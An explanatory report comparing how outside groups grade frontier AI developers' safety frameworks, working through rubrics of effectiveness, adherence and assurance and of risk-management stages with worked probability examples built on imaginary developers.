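# Ways of breaking down the quality of frontier AI safety frameworks: a comparison

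## What is a frontier safety framework, and why divide its quality into parts?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will keep the risks of its most capable models at an acceptable level. These risks are mostly catastrophic, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or its developer losing control of it. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set the threshold for "catastrophic" at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, though they concede that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Companies give these documents different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment. In this report, "safety framework" refers to all of them.

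Several outside groups now grade safety frameworks by dividing quality into parts and judging each part separately. They do not all divide it the same way, so the same framework can do well in one assessment and badly in another.

### What a safety framework contains

The basic mechanism is simple. Suppose that an imaginary developer, Harrow, publishes these rules about biological weapons:

- A model is over the threshold if it gives people with an undergraduate science degree substantial help in making a known biological agent.
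- Before every release, Harrow recruits forty such people. Half of them plan the work with the model and half with a search engine alone, and biologists mark the plans without knowing which are which. If the model's users score at least a fifth higher, the model is over the threshold.
- Harrow will not release a model over the threshold until outside testers have spent a month attacking its filters without success.
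- The chief risk officer decides whether Harrow has met that condition, and only the board can overrule the decision.

Harrow has a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, a safeguard that becomes mandatory at that point, and a named person who decides.

Real safety frameworks mostly follow the same if-then logic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and they switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution.

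The wording is usually looser than Harrow's, and it varies a good deal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models, quotes Anthropic's threshold for weapons. That threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but the phrase doesn't specify how much help is significant. OpenAI has two levels. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development. NVIDIA gives each model a risk score from one to five, and higher scores require more senior approval. xAI ties its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. Cohere's document is largely about other matters, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs, and a reader could fairly question whether it belongs in the same category.

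### From the first frameworks to the present count

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first safety framework that September. OpenAI published one in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Magic, a much smaller developer, in July 2024. The UK government also recommended much the same approach in 2023, under the name "responsible capability scaling". It advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each, and be ready to pause if the mitigations are not in place.

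What turned a habit of a few companies into an expectation of the industry was a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes:

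1. Companies effectively identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models.
2. Companies are accountable for developing and deploying those models safely.
3. Companies' approaches are appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments.

The first outcome takes up five of the eight paragraphs. Companies promise to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and plan mitigations to keep risk below them. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can do that. The second outcome takes up one paragraph, in which companies promise to keep these commitments and to assign the roles and resources needed to do so. Under the third, they promise to report publicly on what they have done, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information, and to explain what part outsiders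 play in assessing the risks and the framework. Each company sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" such as its home government, and the commitments do not specify an acceptable level of risk.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that the number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. METR names the twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By then four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to twenty, so eight signatories had not fully met their commitment. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the eight had published no framework, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

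At least thirteen companies now have a frontier safety framework. The newest is from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which was not among the twenty signatories in Seoul. Its policy, posted on 3 December 2026, covers four areas of risk (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and sorts the company's unreleased models into three tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that the policy restricts when DeepSeek may publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its former name Zhipu, had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence in June.

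Safety frameworks were voluntary at first, but California now requires large developers to publish one. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises the law, which has been in force since January 2026. Developers also keep revising their frameworks, so a grade applies only to the version assessed. METR's survey of December 2025 used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since July.

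### What a framework has, and what makes it good

Which components a safety framework has is a separate question from whether it is good, though the two are easy to confuse. Alaga and colleagues find four components in a typical framework: identifying risks, assessing them, mitigating them, and governing the process so that people stick to it. Harrow's four rules touch on each.

A second imaginary company, Calder, also has a threshold for biological weapons, but only a model that designs and produces a new pathogen with no human help would reach it. Calder's test is a multiple-choice quiz. Its safeguard is "appropriate mitigations", and the head of sales decides whether they are appropriate. An inventory of components, such as METR's list of common elements, could be identical for Harrow and Calder, even though hardly anyone would trust the two equally to prevent a disaster.

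The components of a framework are easily confused with the criteria for grading it because the same terms are used for both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, grades companies on risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. These are nearly the same as the four components that Alaga and colleagues list. But Alaga and colleagues use their list only to describe what a framework contains and grade it on quite different criteria, while Stelling and colleagues use the components themselves as grading criteria. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees "risk governance" in this literature has to check whether it refers to part of a framework or to a grade for that part.

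Graders divide a framework's quality into parts largely because nobody can observe whether the framework works. Aviation and nuclear power improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers may not get that chance, since some of the harms could be irreversible or global. A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence, because the year would probably have passed without one under a bad framework too. There is little evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks, because most of the documents are recent, little information is public, and no standardised external audits exist, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Graders therefore assess, one at a time, the features that should make a disaster less likely.

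Alaga and colleagues also hope that grades will expose gaps, spur competition between companies that want to look responsible, and give future regulators practice. They want the public to be able to spot "safety washing", where a company overstates how good its framework is. Stelling and colleagues add that once one company has committed to a measure, its competitors have a harder time calling it impractical.

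### Dimensions, criteria, weights and totals

A breakdown is a way of dividing quality into parts, and most breakdowns have levels. A dimension is a broad part of quality, such as governance. A criterion is a question within a dimension, such as whether anyone independent checks the decision to release a model. An indicator is a sign that helps answer that question, such as a risk officer who does not report to the product team. Different groups use different labels. Alaga and colleagues call their dimensions "categories", while the Future of Life Institute calls its own "domains" and puts indicators directly beneath them, without criteria.

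To get from many marks to one result, a grader needs two more things. A weight is the share of the total that a part carries (it has nothing to do with the weights of a model). Aggregation is the rule that combines the marks. Suppose that framework A earns 80 out of 100 for its safeguards and 20 for its governance, and that framework B earns 45 for each:

| Aggregation rule | Framework A | Framework B |
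|---|---|---|
| Both dimensions weigh the same | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 | 45 |
| Governance weighs 70% | 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 | 45 |
| Only the lower mark counts | 20 | 45 |

The marks are the same in every row, yet A leads by five points in the top row and trails by twenty-five in the bottom one. An average lets A's strong safeguards make up for its weak governance. Whether they actually do depends on how companies operate, which can't be settled by arithmetic. If an executive under commercial pressure can waive the safeguards, they are worth little without governance, and the average overstates A's quality.

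A rubric without weights still has this problem, because anyone who adds up its letter grades weights the criteria equally. Alaga and colleagues assign no weights and list this as a limitation of their rubric, since the criteria are unlikely to matter equally.

### Three breakdowns and what hangs on the choice

Alaga and colleagues divide quality into effectiveness (would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it?), adherence (will the company follow it?) and assurance (can third parties establish both?). Stelling and colleagues divide it by the stages of risk management and use 65 weighted criteria to calculate a percentage score. The Future of Life Institute grades whole companies in six domains, one of which is the safety framework, and averages the judgments of seven reviewers.

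How quality is divided determines what evidence graders examine. Stelling and colleagues score only what companies have written down, so a company that wrote an excellent framework and then ignored it would lose no points. A grader using the rubric of Alaga and colleagues could at least record doubts, under adherence, about whether the company would follow its framework. The Future of Life Institute also examines benchmark results, safety incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers, and only four of its 37 indicators concern the framework itself.

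The choice of parts also determines which strengths can offset which weaknesses. In the institute's summer 2026 index, Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers its plans for keeping control of far more capable systems. Its overall grade was still a C+, the highest of the nine companies, helped by a B+ for information sharing. In a breakdown with no domain for information sharing, that openness would have counted less toward the overall grade, or not at all.

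The way a study divides quality also affects the advice it can give. The Future of Life Institute told OpenAI to take away its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and told Meta to strengthen its protections for whistleblowers, which a study confined to safety frameworks might never have raised. Alaga and colleagues admit that grades on criteria as broad as theirs may not translate into recommendations. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, wrote a suggestion for each of 780 pairs of company and criterion. They also calculated that a company that matched the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 51%, compared with a median of 18%. The gap is largest in governance, where the company would score 75% and the median is 20%. A company that wanted a higher score from them would be sensible to start with governance, even if it could prevent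 more harm by improving something else.

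## How does the split into effectiveness, adherence and assurance work?

A safety framework can fail because its rules are inadequate (a lack of effectiveness) or because the company does not follow them (a lack of adherence). Alaga and colleagues built their rubric on that distinction and added a third category, assurance, which covers what outsiders can find out. A grader assumes that the company does everything the document requires when judging effectiveness, and drops that assumption when judging adherence.

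Harrow, the imaginary developer with four rules about biological weapons, could have all three kinds of problem. If forty testers are too few to reveal a dangerous improvement, Harrow has an effectiveness problem, because following the rule perfectly would not fix it. If the chief risk officer's bonus depends on release dates, Harrow has an adherence problem. If Harrow publishes neither the results of its trial nor the findings of its outside testers, its assurance is weak, however good the trial and the testers were.

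### Seven criteria and 21 indicators

The rubric divides the three categories into seven criteria, each with two to four indicators. It leaves graders to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

| Category and criterion | Indicator | What a grader wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness: credibility | Causal pathways | Is there a plausible chain of steps from the company's measures to lower risk? |
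| | Empirical evidence | Do tests or experience suggest that such measures work? |
| | Expert opinion | Do people who know the field expect the framework to work? |
| Effectiveness: robustness | Safety margins | Do safeguards start well before a model becomes dangerous? |
| | Redundancies | If one safeguard fails, will another prevent the harm? |
| | Stress testing | Has anyone deliberately tried to make the measures fail? |
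| | Revisions | Does the company update the framework as it learns? |
| Adherence: feasibility | Commitment difficulty | How hard are the promises to keep? |
| | Developer competence | Does the company have the skills to keep them? |
| | Resources committed | Has it set aside enough money, people and computing power? |
| Adherence: compliance | Ownership | Does a particular person answer for each commitment? |
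| | Incentives | Do staff have reasons to follow the framework? |
| | Monitoring | Does someone inside the company check that they do? |
| | Oversight | Does a body such as the board supervise the people in charge? |
| Adherence: empowerment | Access to resources | Do the people who carry out the framework get what they need? |
| | Autonomy | Can they act without interference from colleagues who want a release? |
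| Assurance: transparency | Clarity | Can a reader tell what the company has promised? |
| | Comprehensiveness | Does the company publish enough detail for a judgment? |
| | Rationales | Does it explain why it chose these measures? |
| Assurance: external scrutiny | Expert review | Do independent experts assess the framework? |
| | Audits | Do independent auditors check what the company does? |

Under adherence, both feasibility and empowerment involve resources. Feasibility concerns what the company as a whole has, while empowerment concerns what the team that runs the tests can use. A company might own enough computing power to run every test it has promised, but it may still break that promise if the testing team has to wait behind product teams for the same machines.

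A company can also improve its feasibility grade by promising less. Calder, the other imaginary developer, would do very well on commitment difficulty because almost nothing it does could break its promise of "appropriate mitigations". A company that faithfully follows an empty framework has achieved very little, so a grader has to read the adherence grades next to the effectiveness grades.

Anthropic faced a version of this trade-off in February 2026, when it removed from its framework the commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, were at first rather negative about the change. They came to think that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice. They had already thought it unlikely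 that Anthropic would pause. In the rubric's terms, the change lowered effectiveness and raised feasibility. Seven separate grades would show both effects, but not whether the trade was worth making.

### What the letters mean

Graders give each criterion one of six letters, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), so a framework receives seven grades. They do not grade the 21 indicators separately. The indicators are meant to make abstract terms like "robustness" concrete enough that two graders interpret them in roughly the same way.

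Harrow might get a B for credibility, since its trial compares the model with a search engine and the biologists mark the plans blind. It would probably do worse on robustness, because its rules provide for only one safeguard, the filters, with no backup if an attacker gets past them in the fifth week. Calder might get an F on both but an A or a B for feasibility.

The letter grades rank frameworks but don't measure how far apart they are. In safety, the step from F to E is probably not the same size as the step from B to A. Going from no test to a poor test may matter more than improving a good one, or it may matter less if the poor test gives people false confidence. Converting the letters to numbers therefore requires an assumption about the size of each step.

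### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues propose three grading methods, and the choice of method largely determines which of the seven criteria a grader can judge from evidence.

Grading by survey takes the fewest resources. The organiser sends the framework and the rubric to a group of experts, each expert grades alone, and the organiser reports the spread of grades. Dozens of people can take part, but most of them would see only public documents, so their grades for compliance and empowerment would depend heavily on the company's reputation. The Future of Life Institute's review panel is the closest existing example, though its members grade on the institute's own domains and use evidence the institute collects for them, including a survey of the companies.

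In a Delphi study, the experts grade in rounds. After each round they see the group's grades and reasons, usually without names, and can change their own grades. This helps when one expert has overlooked a clause, or when two experts have given a grade of C for opposite reasons. It also takes far more of their time, and some of the agreement at the end may come from people deferring to the majority. More discussion doesn't give the experts access to the company, so if Harrow's board overruled its chief risk officer last month and told nobody, they still won't know about it in the third round.

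Auditors can find this out because they can read internal documents and interview staff. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, including Schuett, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how this could work. It distinguishes a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, in which the outsider checks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. These closely match adherence and effectiveness. A compliance review could find that Calder follows its framework fully, even though this would make the public no safer.

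Homewood and colleagues sort what a reviewer might look at into four kinds:

- structural information, such as organisation charts and published policies;
- procedural information, such as internal reports;
- operational information, such as interviews with staff;
- technical information, such as codebases and monitoring systems.

Harrow's organisation chart would show that the chief risk officer can refuse a release, but a grader would need interviews and internal records to learn whether she has ever refused one, or what happened to her afterwards. The least demanding review that Homewood and colleagues describe uses only structural sources, from which a grader would learn little about adherence beyond what a careful reader of the company's website would already know.

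The deeper review requires the company to pay higher reviewers' fees and takes more time from its managers, lawyers and engineers. Some of this burden stays the same however narrow the review is, so it is greatest for small developers. The review also creates a security risk, because reviewers may see how the company protects its model weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case they describe, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to access the banking data of Capital One's customers. Homewood and colleagues think companies can manage such risks by vetting reviewers, dividing their duties and logging the files they open, and point out that banks and cloud providers already accept outside reviews of their security.

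Auditors also depend on the company for access. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Apollo Research, an independent lab that tests models for deceptive behaviour, for a programme that places outside assessors inside the company. Six evaluators were to spend four months there. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), by early December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, and the dispute is unresolved. The programme was not an audit of OpenAI's safety framework, but a framework audit could lead to the same dispute over scope.

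SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety by that date, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by the end of January to review compliance. In the rubric, the auditor belongs under external scrutiny, while the internal team and the board committee belong under compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. How much an outsider should conclude from a company having an auditor will depend on what the auditor gets to see and who pays. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of leading developers, therefore sets out several levels of assurance and considers alternatives to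 having the audited company pay.

### The arithmetic of "if followed"

The relation between effectiveness and adherence is easiest to see as a sum in probability. Let *F* stand for "Harrow follows its framework" and *W* for "the risk stays acceptable". Suppose that a grader puts the chance of *F* at 0.8, and the chance of *W* given *F* at 0.5. Then

P(*F* and *W*) = P(*F*) × P(*W* given *F*) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

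So the chance that Harrow follows its framework and thereby keeps the risk acceptable is 0.4. The risk might also stay acceptable if Harrow ignores its framework, for example because the model turns out to be harmless or staff improvise a good safeguard. If the chance of that, given that Harrow does not follow the framework, is 0.25, it adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the total chance of acceptable risk rises to 0.45. But a grader of frameworks has good reason to focus on the 0.4, since the other 0.05 does not result from following the framework.

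The 0.5 is the product of several chances. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, lists questions a risk manager should try to answer. These include how likely a company is to fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, to fail to detect it once a model has it, and to have no adequate mitigation. Suppose that Harrow, when it follows its rules, has a 0.9 chance of anticipating the capability, a 0.8 chance of detecting a capability it anticipated, and a 0.7 chance of mitigating one it detected. Although each chance is fairly high, their product is only 0.504. MIRI finds that companies' published frameworks almost never address these questions, and takes this as a sign of unwarranted confidence.

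Multiplying the two figures is valid only if both refer to the same occasion, which a grader could easily overlook. Harrow may follow its framework nearly always when doing so delays a release by a few days, but much less often when a competitor is about to release a similar model and the outside testers want another month. An average of 0.8 across all releases is a poor guide to compliance in the second case. If the chance of compliance then is 0.3, the product falls to 0.15, and a dangerous model could well arrive under those conditions.

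Adherence is also a matter of degree. A company might run every test on schedule and publish every report, but waive the one condition that would have delayed a release. It would score very well on the number of commitments kept, but in the calculation above it counts as not having followed its framework.

The same arithmetic clarifies the argument over Anthropic's pause commitment. Suppose a strict promise would work with probability 0.9 if kept but has only a 0.2 chance of being kept, while a modest one would work with probability 0.4 and has a 0.9 chance of being kept. The strict promise then has a 0.18 chance of being kept and working, and the modest one has a 0.36 chance. But Williams and Freund also point out that a public promise to pause makes it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, so it may restrain a company that would never pause. Multiplying effectiveness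 by adherence leaves out this benefit, because it arises when the company breaks its promise.

### Does assurance belong in the product?

Alaga and colleagues tentatively suggest multiplying all three categories. The appeal is that the product is low when any one factor is low, so a company that ignores its framework could not make up for that by describing it well. The probability calculation justifies multiplying effectiveness and adherence, but assurance is harder to fit in.

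Suppose Harrow scores 0.5 for assurance, meaning an even chance that outsiders can establish whether its framework works and whether Harrow follows it. Multiplying by the earlier 0.4 gives 0.2. If outsiders are equally able to find out in good cases and bad ones, this is the chance that Harrow's framework keeps the risk acceptable *and* outsiders can tell. It is not the chance that the risk stays acceptable. A company with the same rules, staff and habits as Harrow that published nothing would score close to zero for assurance, and so close to zero overall, but its model would be exactly as likely as Harrow's to help someone make a weapon.

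One reply is that assurance does reduce risk, because the twin would not keep the same habits for long. Homewood and colleagues expect outside reviews to increase compliance as well as report on it. They cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Reviews might also ease competitive pressure, since a company that can see its rivals keeping their promises has less reason to break its own.

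Assurance does so, however, by changing the other two factors, effectiveness and adherence. Suppose that an annual review raises the chance that Harrow follows its framework from 0.8 to 0.9. The product of effectiveness and adherence then rises from 0.4 to 0.45, which already includes the review's whole benefit. A grader who also multiplies by a higher assurance figure counts the review twice.

Assurance can also reduce risk through people outside the company, provided they have the power to act. A regulator with the power to block Harrow's next release might know only that there is a 0.4 chance that all is well. It must then either allow a release that probably carries unacceptable risk or block one that may be fine. With a perfect audit, it could block the release only if the risk was unacceptable. The public would be safer even though Harrow's rules and habits had not changed. This benefit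 disappears without a regulator, a board or a customer willing to act on the findings. In the least demanding of the reviews that Homewood and colleagues outline, a finding of noncompliance delays nothing. They also warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security, in which case more apparent assurance would increase risk.

Assurance seems better treated as a measure of how far to trust the grades for effectiveness and adherence. Suppose Harrow's documents suggest a 0.7 chance that its framework will work and that the company will follow it, while the typical figure for similar companies is 0.4. An outsider who can verify little should move Harrow's figure towards the typical one, perhaps to 0.55. Multiplying 0.7 by an assurance score of 0.5 would instead give 0.35, which is worse than typical and treats a lack of evidence as evidence of failure. For a company whose documents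 suggest only 0.1, weak assurance should raise the estimate towards 0.4, but multiplication lowers it to 0.05.

If a company could easily prove that it had kept its promises but declines to, its secrecy is sometimes evidence that it broke them. But it may have honest reasons, such as the danger of revealing how its defences work. A grader should weigh those reasons case by case, which a fixed multiplier doesn't allow. Multiplying all three categories together therefore gives a misleading measure of risk, though the product is defensible as a measure of how much public trust a company has earned.

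Outsiders can also check some promises more easily than others. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments that it had committed to publish, including for loss of control, and said that the company may have broken California's law as a result (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Stelling and colleagues give a similar example from xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, after committing to share such results. Anyone can notice that a promised document is missing, but outsiders could not notice a skipped internal security check in the same way. Public evidence on adherence therefore comes disproportionately from promises of transparency, and a company that promises to publish little is less exposed to such complaints.

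### Conceded limitations, and no known use

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge six limitations. Two of them, the lack of weights and the difficulty of turning broad grades into recommendations, follow from using seven general criteria. They also accept that the criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders need expertise in AI safety, which few people have. Some of these experts work for the companies or hope to, which makes an independent panel harder to assemble. The list of criteria may also be incomplete, and graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart. Using fewer grades could ease this last problem but would hide smaller improvements.

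The difficulty of measurement seems the most serious of the six, because it affects some criteria much more than others. A reader can judge clarity fairly well from the document, but can barely judge incentives and autonomy from outside the company, and these directly affect whether it will keep a promise that goes against its interests. Graders without inside access will therefore be most confident about criteria, such as clarity, that have the least effect on the outcome.

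No published work appears to have applied the rubric to a real safety framework. Stelling and colleagues noted in December 2025 that Alaga and colleagues had proposed their criteria without applying them. Even Williams and Freund, whose draft Anderljung commented on, assessed Anthropic's framework in prose without letter grades, although much of their discussion is about whether the company will follow its commitments and whether outsiders can verify its reports.

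The rubric's generality may be one reason. Stelling and colleagues object that a criterion such as robustness is important but doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it. They expect a framework that scores well on their own 65 criteria to also do well on broader rubrics like this one. That is doubtful, at least for effectiveness and adherence. They say they assess whether a company has committed to a process but cannot tell whether the process is any good, so a company could score well for defining thresholds that are far too high. They also score only the documents, and concede that without independent audits, outsiders cannot distinguish a company with strong practices and thin documents from one with detailed promises and poor follow-through.

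## How does grading by the stages of risk management work?

Graders can also divide quality by the stages of managing a risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the version that SaferAI uses, which has four stages: identification (finding the risk), analysis and evaluation (deciding how much of it to accept), treatment (reducing it), and governance (putting the right people in charge of this work).

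### Stages borrowed from older industries

The scheme builds on a 2005 review in which Raz and Hillson compared risk management across industries and found five common steps: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring. Campos and colleagues fold monitoring into treatment. They move the choice of an acceptable level of risk from planning to analysis, since a company may want to measure biological risks in deaths and cyberattacks in dollars. They also make governance a separate stage, as the US standards agency NIST does, because AI is lightly regulated and its risk management is new.

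The methods for modelling a risk come from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree starts from something going wrong and traces the possible consequences, while a fault tree starts from a disaster and works back to its possible causes. Much of the governance stage comes from finance and the rules for listed companies, where board risk committees and independent auditors are common.

Campos and colleagues criticize AI developers for writing their safety frameworks with hardly any reference to the risk management literature. They are most worried that the frameworks don't define a limit on risk. Without such a limit, risk can keep rising as models improve, even though no single release seems to go too far.

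### One risk through four stages

Harrow, the imaginary developer, also worries that criminals will use its next model to attack large companies.

**Identification.** Harrow finds this risk in published lists of AI dangers. Under the scheme, it may leave out a listed risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to its model. It must also look for unlisted dangers by giving testers time and access to explore the model freely. They might find, for example, that the model can now take in very long documents. Even a model with little knowledge of pathogens might then help someone make one by using papers that the person pastes into the conversation.

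Harrow next builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the harm would come about. It makes three estimates:

- Twenty criminal groups a year will try to use the model to plant malware in a large company.
- The model's help will raise each group's chance of success by 10 percentage points.
- One successful attack in fifty will cause more than $500 million in damage.

Multiplying them gives 20 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.04, so without safeguards the model would add about a 4% chance each year of an attack that costly.

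**Analysis and evaluation.** Harrow sets its risk tolerance at a 1% chance a year of causing that much damage. It can't measure this risk directly, so it needs a key risk indicator (KRI), a measurable stand-in for the risk. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chances by ten percentage points. Harrow turns those tasks into a test and, on the experts' advice, sets the KRI threshold at a score of 60%.

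It also needs key control indicators (KCIs), which are measurable stand-ins for how well the safeguards work. Harrow chooses two. Once a model scores 60%, the filters must stop at least nine groups in ten, and the chance that someone steals the model's weights must be at most 10% a year.

These thresholds come from the risk model. If nobody steals the weights, the filters cut the risk from 4% to 0.4%. A thief could run the model without filters, so after a theft the risk is 4% again. The residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is therefore

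0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.76%,

which is below the tolerance of 1%.

Any two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold) determine the third. Suppose a later model raises each group's chance of success by 20 points. The risk doubles to about 8% without safeguards and is about 1.5% with the old ones. Harrow must strengthen the safeguards or stop development until it can. It could also bring the risk within its tolerance by raising the tolerance to 2%, which is a good reason to write the tolerance down before the test results arrive.

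Campos and colleagues give a shorter example of their own. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They label the example fictional and concede that such links between scores, security and risk are hard to establish with current methods. Harrow, for example, estimates that one successful attack in fifty would do that much damage, but it has no long record of attacks that use its model to check the estimate against. If the true figure were one in ten, the same pair of thresholds would leave a residual risk of nearly 4%.

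In the **treatment** stage, Harrow puts three kinds of safeguards in place. Containment measures control who can reach the weights, for example by isolating the computers that store them. Deployment measures, such as filters and identity checks on customers, limit what users can do with the model. Assurance processes provide positive evidence that the model won't do the harm it could do, and they become necessary when a model is so capable that tests can no longer show it to be harmless. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no process that gave strong guarantees of this for language models, so they ask companies for a credible plan to develop one.

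Harrow also repeats its tests at fixed intervals and whenever it has increased the computing power used in training by a set proportion. It continues testing after release, because new tools can make a finished model more capable.

The last stage, **governance**, covers who does what and who checks it. Campos and colleagues divide it into six parts: decision-making, advice and challenge, culture, board oversight, audit, and transparency. Harrow needs a senior manager who is responsible for the cyber risk, rules for deciding on a release, auditors independent of the people they audit, and a way for staff to report problems anonymously.

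Harrow would lose marks here because its chief risk officer decides whether a model may be released. In the scheme, that officer runs the risk management process and challenges the managers who decide, but does not make the decisions, since nobody can be an independent critic of their own choices. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar doubt about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions and also oversees the policy. The scheme follows the practice of other industries, but Harrow's choice can be defended, because executives can ignore an adviser, and an officer with the power to refuse may protect the public better.

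Most of the work in all four stages, including governance, belongs before the final training run. Developers can estimate in advance which thresholds a model will cross by using scaling laws, which predict its performance from the resources used to train it. Strong security takes a long time to build, and staff are under less pressure to cut corners when the release date is far away.

### From maturity ratings to percentages

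SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, a few months before the paper by Campos and colleagues. It gave six companies scores out of 5 for the maturity of their risk management. Chow (2024) reported in TIME that xAI came last with a score of 0. Anthropic led with 2.2, which SaferAI labeled "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", and Meta and Mistral "very weak". In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI reserves "strong" for scores above 4 and finds every company far from that level.

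By July 2025 SaferAI had switched to scoring in percentages. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes a review of published safety frameworks on 65 criteria, each scored from 0 to 100%. Anthropic still had the highest score, but it fell from 2.2 out of 5 (equivalent to 44%) to 35%. Google DeepMind's score also fell, and OpenAI overtook it.

SaferAI had also changed which documents it read, so the lower scores do not show that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had become more careless. The 2024 ratings drew on all public documents, including research papers and the reports that companies publish with their models. The later scores draw on safety frameworks alone. Campos, who founded SaferAI, attributed Google's low score to how few firm commitments its policies contained, despite some good safety research. Under the new rules, that research no longer counted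 towards the score.

Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the narrower scope. First, a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did only once. They mention that Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown risks in 2022. If the current framework leaves it out, a scorer can't tell whether Anthropic still does it. Second, large companies publish more than small ones, which could bias the comparison in their favour. Third, the reports on individual models vary so much in detail, even within one company, that scorers can't treat them consistently.

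These are good reasons if the aim is to find out what a company has committed to do. The scores are therefore best read as ratings of commitments, although SaferAI presents them as ratings of risk management.

### How a framework gets its score

The study by Stelling and colleagues, first published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, covers twelve companies. Each of the 65 criteria has a checklist, and scorers choose from seven marks:

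| Mark | What the scorer found in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some sign of a plan, with few details |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail and only minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including difficult cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

One criterion is how often a company tests its models. Anthropic got 100% because it set an interval in both months and computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, got 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies got 10% or less. Commitments worded as "we may consider" also earn less than those worded as "we will".

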